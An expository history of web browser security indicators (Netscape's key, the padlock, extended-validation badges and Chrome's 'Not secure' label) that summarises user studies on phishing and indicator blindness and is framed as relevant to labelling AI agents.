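# Removing reassuring security indicators, from the browser padlock to extended-validation badges, and what it implies for AI agents

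## What the padlock was meant to tell users, 1994 to 2005

A security indicator is a mark that a web browser displays outside the web page to tell the user about the connection to a site. The best known is the padlock beside the address. From the mid-1990s browsers showed a padlock or similar icon for encrypted pages, and they later added a badge, often green, with the name of the company behind certain sites. Between 2018 and 2023 Google's Chrome removed the company badge from its address bar, replaced the padlock with a neutral icon and began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure". Mozilla's Firefox also removed the company badge. Both marks had failed. Most users never noticed the badge, and although some noticed the padlock, many misread it. Developers of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as editing files or buying things for a user, now face a similar choice about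 labels like "protected" and "safe mode".

### How a browser opens an encrypted page

Data sent over the internet passes through intermediate computers, and the user cannot control the route. Netscape, which made the first browser to reach a mass audience, warned in its handbook that any of these computers could copy the data or pose as its destination. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's ordinary protocol, HTTP, is designed to prevent both. It encrypts data using a protocol that Netscape developed as SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) and whose current versions are called TLS.

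When a user opens a bank's HTTPS address, the bank's server sends the browser a certificate, a signed file that ties a domain name (the part of the address that identifies the site) to a cryptographic key. Each key belongs to a pair, and only one key in the pair can unscramble what the other has scrambled. The owner gives out the public key and keeps the private key secret. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that checks applicants and vouches for the link between name and key. Netscape's *Answers to tough questions*, a chapter of the same handbook, compared a certificate to a driving licence, which links a photograph to a person's identity.

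The browser then checks that the certificate's signature leads back to an authority on its trusted list, that the certificate has not expired, and that the domain name in it matches the one in the address bar. If a check fails, the user sees a warning. Certificates are public, so an impostor could copy one. The server must therefore also show that it holds the matching private key. In the SSL of the 1990s, the browser typically generated a secret, encrypted it with the public key and sent it to the server, and only the holder of the private key could recover it. In current versions, the server signs part of the exchange instead. Both sides then derive a shared key for the session, encrypt everything with it, and add a check value to each message to reveal tampering.

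If the authority did its job and nobody has stolen the private key, these checks establish that nobody on the path can read the data or alter it undetected, and that the party at the other end controls the domain in the address bar. They don't establish that this party is honest, since a fraudster's server can pass every check. They also don't show that the domain belongs to the company the user has in mind, because the browser compares the certificate with the address on the screen and can't determine which address the user meant to visit.

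In the help pages for its later Communicator software, Netscape reminded users that encryption protected web pages only during transmission and that the browser's disk cache kept a readable copy afterwards. Once a card number reached the shop, its safety depended on how well the shop guarded its own computers.

What a certificate reveals about a site's owner depends on what the authority checked. In the mid-1990s, a division of RSA Data Security issued certificates to Netscape's customers and, according to Netscape, verified applicants' identities. Authorities later began to sell cheaper domain-validated (DV) certificates. For these, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by having them place a particular file on the site, but not who the applicant is. The encryption is just as strong, and browsers displayed the same padlock.

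### The key and the padlock

Netscape released its Navigator 1.0 browser in December 1994 (Roselli, 2014, *20 Years Since Netscape Navigator 1.0*). Encrypted pages were rare then, and potential online shoppers worried about sending card numbers across a public network. The worry was common enough that Netscape included it among the "tough questions" in its handbook.

Netscape's handbook said that a customer could send a card number through a secure form without an intermediary obtaining it. "Security technology secures the routes of Internet communication", the company wrote, but the technology did not protect customers from disreputable or careless sellers. The handbook compared this to reading out a card number over the telephone. A caller may be sure that nobody is listening in and that the person on the line works for the right company, but must still decide whether to trust the person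 and the company.

All of this was in the documentation. On the screen, Navigator showed a door key on a blue background in the bottom-left corner of the window when a page was secure, and a broken key on grey when it was not. A bar across the top of the page turned blue or grey to match. The number of teeth on the key showed the strength of the encryption. One tooth meant medium-grade encryption, such as the 40-bit kind that the US government approved for export. Netscape estimated that a computer running 64 million instructions per second would need a year to break 40-bit encryption. Two teeth meant high-grade encryption, such as the 128-bit kind available inside the United States.

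Netscape replaced its key icon with a padlock in Communicator, released in 1997. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), Google's announcement of the padlock's replacement, dates the lock to "early versions of Netscape", but the earliest versions had the key. Netscape defined the new icon just as narrowly, saying that a locked padlock meant the contents of the window and the connection were encrypted. A guide from the magazine Australian PC User was already a little looser, telling readers that encryption made it "safer to send sensitive information".

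Encryption was so unusual in these years that Microsoft's Internet Explorer at one point popped up an alert to announce it, according to Google's post, as quoted by Chrome Unboxed. Marking encrypted pages made sense when most pages were unprotected. The padlock also gave advisers something simple to teach. CITP's *Web Browser Security User Interfaces*, from a Princeton research centre, describes years in which banks, shops and "geek grandchildren" told people to look for it. In a 2004 discussion on the weblog Financial Cryptography, one commenter said beginners were usually told that the little lock means a secure channel between their desktop and Amazon's server. That was accurate, but users could easily remember the lock and forget that it referred to the channel. By 2019 the FBI was telling the public "Do not trust a website just because it has a lock icon", a warning that Google researchers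 von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022) quote in *It builds trust with the customers*.

### Positive, negative, passive and active indicators

Researchers classify indicators by what triggers them and by how they reach the user. A positive indicator, such as Netscape's blue key, appears when something is secure, and a negative indicator, such as the broken key, appears when something is insecure. A passive indicator, such as the coloured bar above the page, has an effect only if the user notices it. An active indicator interrupts the user, as Netscape's dialog box did when someone was about to submit a form without encryption. Every indicator can be classified in both ways, so the padlock is positive and passive, and Internet Explorer's pop-up was positive and active.

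Netscape's first design put a negative mark on every unencrypted page, but browsers gradually lost it. Firefox 1.0.1, as described in *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006), showed four separate signs on encrypted pages and none of them on other pages, so users had to notice when the signs were missing. After examining about 200 attacks in an industry archive, Dhamija and colleagues concluded that many people do not notice their absence.

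They also pointed out that a fraudster could paste a picture of a padlock into the page itself, where the browser's maker doesn't control what appears. Some legitimate companies did the same because their login forms sat on unencrypted pages and only the submission was secure, so customers learned to accept a padlock anywhere on the screen. At this stage the argument rested on an analysis of attacks, and the claims about users were hypotheses still to be tested in the laboratory.

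### A safe place or a protected journey

The best-known early criticism of the padlock concerned the icon itself. For *Users' conceptions of web security*, Friedman, Hurley and colleagues (2002) interviewed 72 people for about two hours each: 24 from a rural community in Maine, 24 from a professional suburb in New Jersey and 24 from a high-technology community in California. Participants first defined a secure connection and drew one. They then judged whether each of four browser screenshots showed a secure connection, and gave their reasons. Many people in all three communities judged wrongly.

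Friedman and colleagues argued that the icon was part of the problem. In a passage quoted by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, they wrote that a key or padlock conveys "the idea of a 'place' that can be made secure", while a secure connection concerns information in transit. People lock houses, safes and diaries, so a lock on a web page can suggest that the site itself is a safe place. A sealed envelope would be closer to what HTTPS provides, because it protects a message in transit and people don't take it as evidence that the recipient is honest.

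The word "secure" can also mislead users. Nissenbaum, Friedman and Felten (2001), in *Computer Security*, a paper from the same project, observed that in ordinary speech security means safety from whatever harms a person reasonably fears. Engineers use narrower categories, such as confidentiality and integrity. A browser can therefore correctly describe a connection as "secure" in the engineer's sense and still leave the user with a false belief about their safety.

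Participants in a debate on a Mozilla security mailing list disagreed about how much the interviews proved. Ian G (2005) read the results as showing that 40 to 50 per cent of average users failed to recognise an insecure connection and that over half misunderstood what "secure connection" meant. He objected that still images in isolation were an unfair test and expected people to do better while browsing. He also doubted that the study showed users taking the padlock to mean "safe to enter my card number", as another participant had proposed. He guessed that the misunderstanding arose because people take their idea of security from the threats they hear about, and news reports of fraud nearly always involve data stolen from a website, hardly ever data intercepted in transit. That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. Later studies also found misunderstandings. Krombholz,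 Busse and colleagues, in *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn't Need 2FA*, found users confusing encryption with authentication, and von Zezschwitz and colleagues found that 89 per cent of the 1,880 people they surveyed held some misconception about the padlock.

Browser developers saw the danger early. Around 2001 jgmyers, a contributor to Mozilla, the project that inherited Netscape's browser code, opened a request titled *add "weak crypto" lock icon* so that users could tell weak encryption from strong. One volunteer suggested red, yellow and green locks. Another replied that green means "safe to go", which no strength of encryption can guarantee, and that a red lock would make weak encryption look worse than none at all. Discussion then turned to bronze, silver and gold locks, but the volunteer who had drawn them said he worried more about someone breaking into a company's database than about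 theft in transmission. No colour of lock could show that risk. Mozilla closed the request as invalid after about twenty years.

### Phishing with a valid padlock

Phishing means luring people to a fraudulent copy of a website to collect their passwords or card numbers. The technique is older than the common use of the word. *Web Spoofing* (Balfanz, Felten and colleagues, 1996) described how an attacker could build a "shadow copy" of the entire web, route a victim's browsing through it and record every password typed. The attacker's server could run a real encrypted session of its own, so the browser's security icon appeared as usual.

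The padlock does not protect users from a fraudster who imitates their bank. Suppose he registers a domain made of the bank's name followed by "-login". He proves to a certificate authority that he controls the domain and receives a DV certificate. He then copies the bank's pages and emails its customers a link. When a customer follows it, the certificate is valid and matches the domain in the address bar, so the browser shows a closed padlock. The browser encrypts the customer's password and sends it to the fraudster. The address is the only clue to the fraud in the browser's frame, and Dhamija and colleagues noted that some users cannot read addresses well enough to spot it. They may assume that any domain beginning with "ebay" belongs to eBay, or overlook a digit 1 in place of the last letter of "paypal".

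By the mid-2000s, criminals were using encrypted connections in phishing attacks. *More than 450 phishing attacks used SSL in 2005*, by the British internet monitoring company Netcraft, lists attacks in which fraudsters bought certificates for sound-alike domains. It also describes attacks that would have fooled even users who read the address carefully, because the attacker exploited a flaw in the bank's own website to insert a fake form. The form arrived over the bank's real encrypted connection, with the bank's real domain in the address bar. By the first quarter of 2021, 82.7% of phishing attacks used certificates, according to a figure from the security firm PhishLabs that von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite.

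Early Navigator let users check who was behind a site. Netscape's *Menu items* told users who wanted to be sure of the organisation to open the Document Information window and examine the certificate's subject, which listed country, state, organisation and locality under codes such as C, ST, O and L. They were to check that the organisation appeared with "the name and location you expect". This left the identity check to users, few of whom had any reason to open the window, and a DV certificate had no verified company name to put there. To remedy this, certificate authorities and browser makers worked from 2005 on the extended-validation certificate, which would put a verified company name beside the address.

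## Extended-validation badges and the first experiments on users, 2005 to 2009

### Why browser makers wanted a verified company name

In 2005 Internet Explorer showed its padlock at the bottom of the window. Eric Lawrence, who worked on the browser's security display that year, recalled in text/plain's *Extended Validation Certificates* (2016) that users responded to the lock but took it to mean they were safe. A look-alike domain such as BankOfTheVVest.com, with two Vs in place of the W, could also have a valid certificate and show the lock. Lawrence's team planned a button next to the address bar that would name both the site's owner and the certificate authority. They hoped that naming the authorities would shame those that sold $20 certificates after very little checking.

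Then the team described the plan to some of the authorities. They liked the idea of seeing their names on the screen but asked Microsoft not to copy Opera, a rival browser that had just begun to display the organisation and location from a site's certificate. The authorities explained that they checked only the domain name. Microsoft's developers asked whether they at least left out the fields they had not checked. They replied, "Nah, we just copy 'em over". A browser that displayed the company name from such a certificate could therefore be showing whatever the applicant had typed.

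In November 2005 developers of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Opera and Konqueror met in Toronto. Microsoft's report of the meeting, *Better Website Identification and Extended Validation Certificates in IE7 and Other Browsers*, explained that there was no standard way to tell how much background checking a site had undergone. The developers wanted common rules for a more rigorous certificate and a more prominent display for sites that had one. Members of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and software makers, began working together in 2005 and adopted the first version of the rules for extended-validation (EV) certificates in June 2007 (CA/Browser Forum, 2013).

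EV also gave browser makers a new way to discipline the authorities. Until then, their only severe penalty was to remove an authority from the browser's trusted list, which would have broken every site that had bought a certificate from it. Lawrence wrote on text/plain that authorities did not take this threat seriously because they knew users would blame the browser. With EV, a browser maker could take away the special display instead. The sites would keep working, but the authority's customers would demand refunds.

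Some site owners suspected that EV was a way to raise prices. A reader commenting on a Microsoft announcement in June 2007 put VeriSign's price at $2,695 for two years, and said that in the late 1990s companies had needed a business registration number and had to "jump through lots of hoops" for an ordinary $395 certificate. On this view, certificate authorities had quietly dropped those checks and were now charging extra to restore them. Another commenter replied that prices varied widely between sellers, but agreed that the main use of EV was to standardise the checks.

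### What an authority had to check

The CA/Browser Forum's first *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2007) gave EV certificates two primary purposes. One was encryption, which every certificate already supported. The other was to give the user "reasonable assurance" that a specific legal entity controlled the website, identified by its name, business address, place of incorporation and registration number. Helping to combat phishing was only one of the secondary purposes.

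Before issuing a certificate, the authority had to verify that the applicant legally existed, was operating, and had a physical place of business with a working address and telephone number. It also had to verify the applicant's claim to the domain, and the name, job title and authority of the person signing for the applicant. The rules let authorities rely on sources such as government registers and letters from lawyers or accountants, and required an independent audit of each authority every year. The CA/Browser Forum still maintains these rules, most recently in its *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2026).

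Under the drafts used before June 2007, only incorporated businesses and government bodies could apply for an EV certificate. The final version also admitted sole traders and partnerships, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Extended Validation Guidelines v1 Released!* (Diorinos, 2007). The EV badge meant that a company's identity had been verified but, like the padlock, did not mean that the company was honest.

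### The green bar and what it asked of users

Internet Explorer 7 turned the whole address bar green at a site with an EV certificate. Beside the address, the company's name alternated with the name of the authority that had checked it. An ordinary HTTPS site got a padlock and no colour. The browser's phishing filter turned the bar yellow at suspicious sites and red at known phishing sites. Microsoft switched the green bar on in February 2007, as it announced in *IE7 at RSA San Francisco* (2007). Four months later, Diorinos counted more than 1,000 sites that used it.

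In March 2008 Internet Explorer 7 was still the only finished browser that supported EV, according to *Exploring User Reactions to New Browser Cues for Extended Validation Certificates* (Sobey, Biddle and colleagues, 2008). Mozilla was preparing a much less prominent indicator for Firefox 3, a small clickable area to the left of the address that opened a panel about the site's identity.

Security specialists disagreed about the plan from the start. Schneier, in *The New Internet Explorer*, welcomed coloured address bars as an excellent idea. Shostack, in *Meet The New Browser Security, Same as the Old Browser Security?*, thought that treating phishing as a shortage of strong identity standards would probably make it worse. Yiu, in *Improving SSL*, Microsoft's launch announcement of November 2006, did not expect EV to eradicate phishing but called it a significant step forward in protecting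 consumers.

The green bar was supposed to protect a Bank of the West customer by showing her the bank's name at the genuine site. At the double-V site she sees a white address bar with a padlock, because a fraudster cannot get an EV certificate in the bank's name without deceiving a certificate authority. Nothing on the screen is false or alarming, and she sees the same white bar at most of the honest shops she visits. The badge protects her only if she noticed the green bar on earlier visits, remembers that this bank has one, and realises that it is missing before she types her password.

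Dhamija and colleagues had suspected this weakness when they examined their archive of phishing attacks. People rarely think about security when they go online, and a missing indicator doesn't prompt them to.

### Looking for fakes on purpose

Dhamija and colleagues followed their analysis with a laboratory test. They recruited 22 university staff and students, nearly all from non-technical fields, and showed each 20 websites in Firefox. Seven were genuine and twelve were fakes, nine of them copied from real attacks. The researchers used the last site to start a conversation about certificates. They told participants that some sites were fraudulent and asked them to say which, give reasons and rate their confidence.

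The participants judged 11.6 of 19 sites correctly on average, with scores ranging from 6 to 18. The most successful fake was a copy of Bank of the West's home page at the double-V address, which 20 of the 22 participants thought was real. Seventeen mentioned the page's content as a reason. Two pointed to an animated bear, and one of them said it "would take a lot of effort to copy". Even a participant who banked there and had expert security knowledge accepted the page. A genuine page for mobile customers of the broker E*Trade had a plain design and an unfamiliar address, and 77 per cent of participants rejected it.

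Five of the 22 participants judged sites only by what was on the page, ignoring the browser's frame, and had the five lowest scores. Eight also looked at the address but not for any sign of encryption. Two checked the address and looked for "https", five looked for the padlock as well, and only two ever examined a certificate. In interviews afterwards, 15 participants said they never paid attention to the padlock, and 17 had not noticed that Firefox also turned the address bar yellow on encrypted pages.

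The researchers had told everyone to look for fakes, so these people were probably more alert than ordinary users. The experiment therefore could not measure inattention or show what people do when they simply want to pay a bill. It did show that many people do not know which signs to check even when they are trying hard.

*Gathering evidence* (Whalen and Inkpen, 2005) had come closer to that situation with an eye tracker, which recorded where on the screen participants looked. They carried out ordinary online tasks, including logging in and buying things, with account and card details the researchers supplied. For the second half of the session, the researchers told them to behave securely. Participants commonly looked at the lock, but they almost never clicked it to see the certificate, and they stopped looking for security information once they had signed in. Some searched for the padlock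 in the wrong part of the window.

*Real World Decision Making Logging Into Secure vs Insecure Websites* (2017) reports that Whalen and Inkpen found no security-directed behaviour at all until they prompted it. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) makes the weaker claim that many participants did not check whether a page was secure in the first half of the study, because the data was not their own. If that was the reason, the result might be weak evidence of how people behave when their own money is at stake.

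### Customers of a real bank

Schechter and colleagues therefore had some people use their own bank accounts. They recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University, 91 per cent of them students, and divided them into three groups. Nineteen played the part of a doctor doing his banking. Another 20 played the same part but were also told that the doctor cared about protecting his password. The remaining 28 logged in to their own accounts. All used Internet Explorer 6, which had no green bar, so the experiment tested the older signs of a secure site.

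Each participant sat alone in a classroom and looked up harmless details, such as whether the number of pennies in the account was odd or even. Software on the laptop made the connection look less safe at each of three logins. At the first login, it removed the padlock and the "https". At the second, it also replaced the participant's site-authentication image with a notice saying that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" feature. The customer chooses the image in advance, and the bank displays it above the password box on the theory that an impostor will not know which picture to show. At the third login, the software showed a full-page warning, copied from Internet Explorer 7, that advised the participant not to continue. The real connection to the bank remained encrypted throughout.

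The table shows how many people entered their password each time. The totals shrink because the researchers left out anyone whose behaviour they could not confirm.

| Sign of an attack | Playing a role | Playing a role, told to value security | Using own account | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 | 63 of 63 |
| No site-authentication image | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 | 58 of 60 |
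| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 | 30 of 57 |

Everyone still logged in when the padlock was removed, and no one mentioned its absence when asked about difficulties with the task. The image is more like an EV badge, since it too works only if the customer notices when it is missing. The bank had repeatedly told its customers not to log in without the image, but 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts logged in when it was missing.

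Everyone saw the three signs in the same order, so a person who stopped at the warning may have been reacting partly to what came before. The table therefore cannot show whether warnings work better than missing signs. Schechter and colleagues kept the order fixed because they wanted to compare the groups. They scored each person by the number of signs ignored before stopping, and found that people using their own accounts behaved more securely than all the role-players combined (p = 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 times in 100). The difference between own-account users and the plain role-playing group was not statistically significant, and telling role-players to value security did not make them behave more securely.

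The finding suggests that most other studies of the period may have exaggerated people's carelessness, because they relied on invented accounts. But all 27 people whose own accounts were at risk also ignored the padlock's disappearance, so the finding isn't evidence that the padlock worked.

The psychologist Andrew Patrick, who later worked with Sobey on the Firefox study, thought the experiment overstated the problem. In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, Patrick (2007) pointed out that people in experiments try to please the researchers and finish what they start. These participants had volunteered to "help make online banking better", and refusing to log in would have meant failing the task. The gradual increase in risk may also have made them more likely to continue. Three people had refused to take part because of privacy concerns, and Patrick suspected that five others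 who said they had forgotten their login details were hiding similar worries. He proposed giving participants another task, such as drawing up an investment plan, in which logging in to the bank would be incidental.

A colleague of Dhamija replied beneath the article that people forget passwords all the time, and that worrying about researchers watching you bank is different from looking for a padlock. Another commenter observed that a cheap measure which stopped 8 per cent of thefts might still be good value. Patrick's criticism applies most strongly to the exact percentages for the image and the warning. People could resist the pressure to continue, since 27 stopped at the warning page. Patrick himself expected "limited success" from any technique that required users to notice a difference while banking.

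### Testing the green bar

The first controlled test of the EV badge took place in September 2006, before Microsoft switched it on for the public. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, recruited 27 people, mostly from the Seattle area, and randomly divided them into three groups. Everyone began by logging in to the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites with usernames and passwords that the researchers provided. One group saw the green bar on these sites after reading the part of Internet Explorer's help file that described it. A second group saw the bar without any explanation, and a control group never saw it.

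All the participants then classified 12 sites as genuine or fake. Some of the fakes had look-alike addresses, including the double-V one. Others were "picture-in-picture" attacks, in which a web page contains a drawing of an entire browser window, with an address bar and padlock. In this study, users could drag the drawn window around and click its padlock to read false certificate details. The researchers also included a real PayPal page that confuses people because it asks for a password but not a username.

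The green bar gave no significant help against either kind of attack. People who saw it without explanation performed about as well as people who never saw it, and none of them said afterwards that they had used its colour. Four people in the group that read the help file said they had, so the explanation got some people to pay attention to the badge, but their group was no better at spotting fakes.

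Reading the help file made people more trusting. Those who read it were more likely to accept the confusing PayPal page, which was genuine, than the unexplained-badge group (p = 0.031) or the control group (p = 0.032). They were also more likely than the control group to accept the drawn browser windows, which were fake (p = 0.042). For those windows, the difference from the unexplained-badge group just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and no other difference between the groups was significant. With 27 people in three groups, these results are suggestive at best, and the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the badge.

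Jackson and colleagues plausibly attributed the help-file result to the file's description of the phishing filter, which led several readers to expect a warning at every fake site. When no warning appeared, they relaxed and overlooked the missing green bar. Because participants read about both features together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of explaining EV from that of explaining the filter. The researchers planned a further study to do so.

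Across all groups, 63 per cent of participants accepted the picture-in-picture attacks. Look-alike addresses fooled people 48 per cent of the time without a warning, and 11 per cent of the time when the address bar turned yellow and the browser labelled the page suspicious. Nobody accepted the one page that the filter blocked completely. The researchers cautioned that all the participants knew they were looking for fakes, so the browser's signals would probably be less effective for people who were not.

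### Whether the display was to blame

On 22 January 2007, a member of a web standards group shared the study on the group's mailing list. Hallam-Baker (2007), who worked for VeriSign, a leading seller of EV certificates, replied the same day. He called the result an attack on the "IE7 EV experience and not on the EV certificate concept". He also could not see how he would mistake a browser inside a browser, launched from an email, for a genuine one.

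His employer had an obvious interest, but it was fair to distinguish the certificates from the way browsers displayed them. A member of the Mozilla project who saw promise in EV had made the same distinction in a comment on Yiu's announcement. Jackson and colleagues had tested one browser's design on people who had never seen it before, not whether authorities checked companies properly. If the design was at fault, a better one ought to get better results.

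Sobey and colleagues tried this with 28 people at a Canadian university. They compared the unobtrusive identity area in a test version of Firefox 3 with their own redesign, a white button with three green lights. One light meant no trusted certificate, two meant an ordinary certificate and three meant EV. Participants looked up prices in seven similar online shops and, after each one, rated from 1 to 10 how willing they were to use their own credit card there. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

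None of the 28 participants noticed Mozilla's version. Fifteen noticed the redesign, so Hallam-Baker was right that display mattered. But only three people used the lights in their decisions, and nobody clicked the button to find out more. One participant said they did not understand what it meant. Participants who looked at no security indicator spent 3.5 per cent of their time looking at any part of the browser's frame, and those who did look at indicators spent less than 9 per cent.

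The ratings were less favourable to the EV concept. The eleven people who looked at some security indicator during every task were the users most likely to benefit from a badge. On average, they rated unencrypted shops 3.41, shops with ordinary certificates 5.50 and shops with EV certificates 5.95. The increase for an ordinary certificate was statistically significant, but the further increase for EV was not. These people valued some sign of security but did not reliably distinguish a verified company from a verified domain. Sobey and colleagues attributed this to a lack of education, since nobody had told the participants what EV was. Most were also unused to Firefox, and some noticed the button only towards the end, so longer exposure might have helped. That question remained open until Google measured the badge's effect on Chrome users in a field experiment published in 2019.

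The Canadian study included no fake sites, so it could not show whether anyone would notice that the badge was missing. Redesigning the badge would not have solved the picture-in-picture problem either, because the attacker draws the browser window and can copy whatever indicator the real browser uses. The bank's certificate plays no part in what the victim sees, however carefully an authority has checked the bank. Hallam-Baker may well have been able to recognise such a window, but most of the people in the experiment could not.

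His defence works better for the purposes of EV that don't depend on users. Common rules gave browser makers a standard to hold authorities to, and in 2011 the Forum adopted baseline requirements that covered ordinary certificates as well. The experiments gave little reason to expect that a more attractive badge would help users at a fake site. Dhamija and colleagues had already concluded that alerting people when a site could not be trusted was at least as important as showing them when it could. Sobey's team considered a red light for sites without certificates but decided against it, because many legitimate sites in 2008 offered no encryption and would have shown the red light too.

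## Browsers begin marking insecure pages instead of secure ones, 2014 to 2018

### How encryption became ordinary

In 2008, a warning on unencrypted sites would have appeared across much of the legitimate web. The same was true in late 2013, when Firefox loaded only about a quarter of its pages over HTTPS, according to *HTTPS or bust*, a history of the change by Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. By February 2018 the share had reached 69.7 per cent. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), written for Chrome's security team, reports that Chrome's share rose from between 30 and 45 per cent in 2015 to between 95 and 99 per cent around 2020, then levelled off. All these figures count page loads, so popular sites weigh heavily in them.

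Certificates became free during these years. In September 2014 Cloudflare began giving them to the roughly two million sites on its network. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a new certificate authority, opened to the public. It issued domain-validated certificates for free, and software on a site's own server could request and renew them automatically.

Google also used its search engine to encourage encryption. VentureBeat's *Chrome will start marking HTTP sites that transmit passwords or credit cards* reports that Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in August 2014 and indexing the HTTPS version of pages by default in December 2015. Browser makers also began to withhold features from unencrypted pages. In February 2015 a Google engineer proposed that these pages lose access to the user's location, among other things, and in January 2018 Mozilla restricted all new web features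 to encrypted pages. Site owners therefore had good reasons to switch to HTTPS even if visitors never looked at the address bar.

It is hard to say how much each measure contributed. In Cloudflare's table, the HTTPS share of Firefox page loads rose by about 8 percentage points in the sixteen months before Let's Encrypt opened and by about 18 in the year after January 2017, when Chrome began labeling some insecure pages. Free certificates had also had a year to spread by then.

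### The case for marking the exceptions

In December 2014 Chris Palmer, of Chrome's security team, emailed other developers a proposal that browsers mark unencrypted pages as insecure. The text is preserved in *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Browsers already warned users when a site's encryption was faulty, but displayed no warning when a site had no encryption. So a shop whose certificate had expired the day before looked more dangerous than one that had never had a certificate. The team cited the 2007 experiment on bank customers, who had all logged in without the padlock, as evidence that people do not notice a missing sign.

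The proposal included a possible timetable based on the share of browsing that was secure. Browsers would mark unencrypted pages as dubious once that share passed 65 per cent and as non-secure once it passed 75 per cent. Above 85 per cent, they would stop marking secure pages. The team offered these numbers only as a starting point for discussion, but Chrome's later steps came fairly close to them.

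In the last stage, browsers treat HTTPS as the default, leaving secure pages unmarked and labelling only insecure ones. The timetable depended on HTTPS adoption because users learn to ignore a warning they see on most pages. In late 2014, about a third of Firefox's page loads used HTTPS, so a "Not secure" label would have appeared on about two pages in three, nearly all of them harmless in practice. At 95 per cent adoption, the label appears on one page in twenty, and users have some reason to look at it.

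### Choosing a mark people could understand

The white page icon that Chrome showed on unencrypted pages was a poor warning. In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, a paper presented in June 2016, Felt, Reeder and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, described meeting many tech-savvy people in India who did not associate Chrome's indicators with security. To find out how common this was, the researchers wrote a Chrome extension. When a volunteer opened an ordinary web page, the extension showed them a picture of an address bar like the one they had just seen and asked what the symbol beside the address meant. Between May and September 2015, 733 people answered about the green lock and another 596 about the page icon.

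Almost everyone connected the lock with security. About 40 per cent described the connection, for example as encrypted or private, and about a third named the protocol. Only about 3 per cent said the lock meant the site was trustworthy. The page icon was much less clear. Only 21 per cent said it meant something was not secure, while 8 per cent called it the sign of a regular web page, 9 per cent confused it with the small logo that sites can display, and 1.5 per cent thought it meant the page was secure. The most common answers described the menu that opens when a user clicks the icon, but Felt and colleagues suspected that people had clicked it after reading the question.

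The 3 per cent figure probably understates how many people misread the lock. Most volunteers heard about the extension from the Chrome Web Store or technology sites, 90 per cent were men and 71 per cent were under 35. The researchers therefore expected ordinary users to understand less. Volunteers also answered in their own words, and more than a third wrote about security in general. An answer such as "The website is secure" could mean that the connection was secure or that the shop was honest.

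The team then tested replacements. They drew eight simple shapes in five colours and showed 1,000 Americans pairs of icons in the same colour. Half the participants chose the icon that better represented a secure connection, and the other half chose the one that better represented an insecure connection. No icon won clearly, but the shield and the lock did best as signs of security. The researchers kept the lock because browser users had already learned to look for it. They chose a red triangle for faulty encryption because it stayed legible at small sizes. They wanted a milder icon for plain HTTP and settled on a black circle with an exclamation mark, later redrawn to look more like the information symbol in the hope that curious users would click it.

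Felt and colleagues also tested seven phrases beside each of the three icons on 6,462 people. Next to the green lock, "secure" left the fewest people feeling "not at all safe", 12 per cent against 23 per cent for "https". Of the people who saw "secure", 65 per cent said there was no risk that someone might install malware, create a technical bug, alter the page, or steal what the user read and typed. Since a site can deliver malware over an encrypted connection, "secure" scored well partly by reassuring people about a danger that encryption does not remove. The researchers saw that people read the indicators as signs of security in general, but they still preferred "secure" to "https", which had also done well, because "secure" was less technical.

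When shown "Not secure" beside the black circle, 58 per cent of respondents said they would leave the site, compared with 38 per cent for "http". People often act differently when they want what is on the page, and 17 per cent said they would leave even a site with a green lock and the word "secure". The researchers chose a green lock and "Secure" for valid HTTPS, the black circle and "Not secure" for HTTP, and the red triangle and "Not secure" for HTTPS with a serious fault. They planned to launch these indicators with Chrome 53, introducing the HTTP wording gradually to avoid frightening people away from the internet.

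Some of the alternatives in use were worse. UC Browser for the iPhone showed a green shield on every page, encrypted or not. In most browsers, users who clicked past a full-page malware warning then saw a neutral or reassuring mark next to the malicious site's address.

### Chrome and Firefox change their labels

Google announced the first step in September 2016. In the Chrome post *Moving Towards a More Secure Web*, Emily Schechter (2016) justified a gradual approach, citing the finding that users become blind to warnings that appear too often. (The bank experiment was by a different Schechter.) More than half of Chrome's desktop page loads already used HTTPS, but users would still have seen a warning very often if Chrome had labeled all the others. Google therefore started with the pages where an eavesdropper could do the most damage.

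| Chrome version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | January 2017 | "Not secure" on HTTP pages that ask for a password or card number |
| 62 | October 2017 | "Not secure" also when the user types anything into an HTTP page, and on all HTTP pages in Incognito mode |
| 68 | July 2018 | "Not secure" on every HTTP page |
| 69 | September 2018 | Green "Secure" label removed from HTTPS pages, leaving a grey padlock |
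| 70 | October 2018 | "Not secure" turns red when the user enters data on an HTTP page |

Three months after the first step, Schechter (2017) reported in *Next steps toward more connection security* that HTTP pages with password or card forms accounted for a 23 per cent smaller share of desktop navigations. Sites were already moving to HTTPS, so the label cannot explain the whole drop. But over roughly the same period, the unencrypted share of all Firefox page loads in Cloudflare's table fell by only about 9 per cent, from 48.1 to 43.7 per cent. The comparison is rough, because it mixes two browsers and login pages may have been switching faster than others anyway, but it suggests that the label had some effect on the sites that carried it.

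Chrome's "Not secure" label was meant for site owners as much as for visitors. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*, which announced the launch of Chrome 68, said the aim was to help users understand that a connection was not secure and to motivate the site's owner to fix it. A shop can lose sales if even a few customers notice the label at the checkout, and it can remove the label in an afternoon with a free certificate. A missing padlock gave the shop no similar incentive, because customers did not notice that it was missing.

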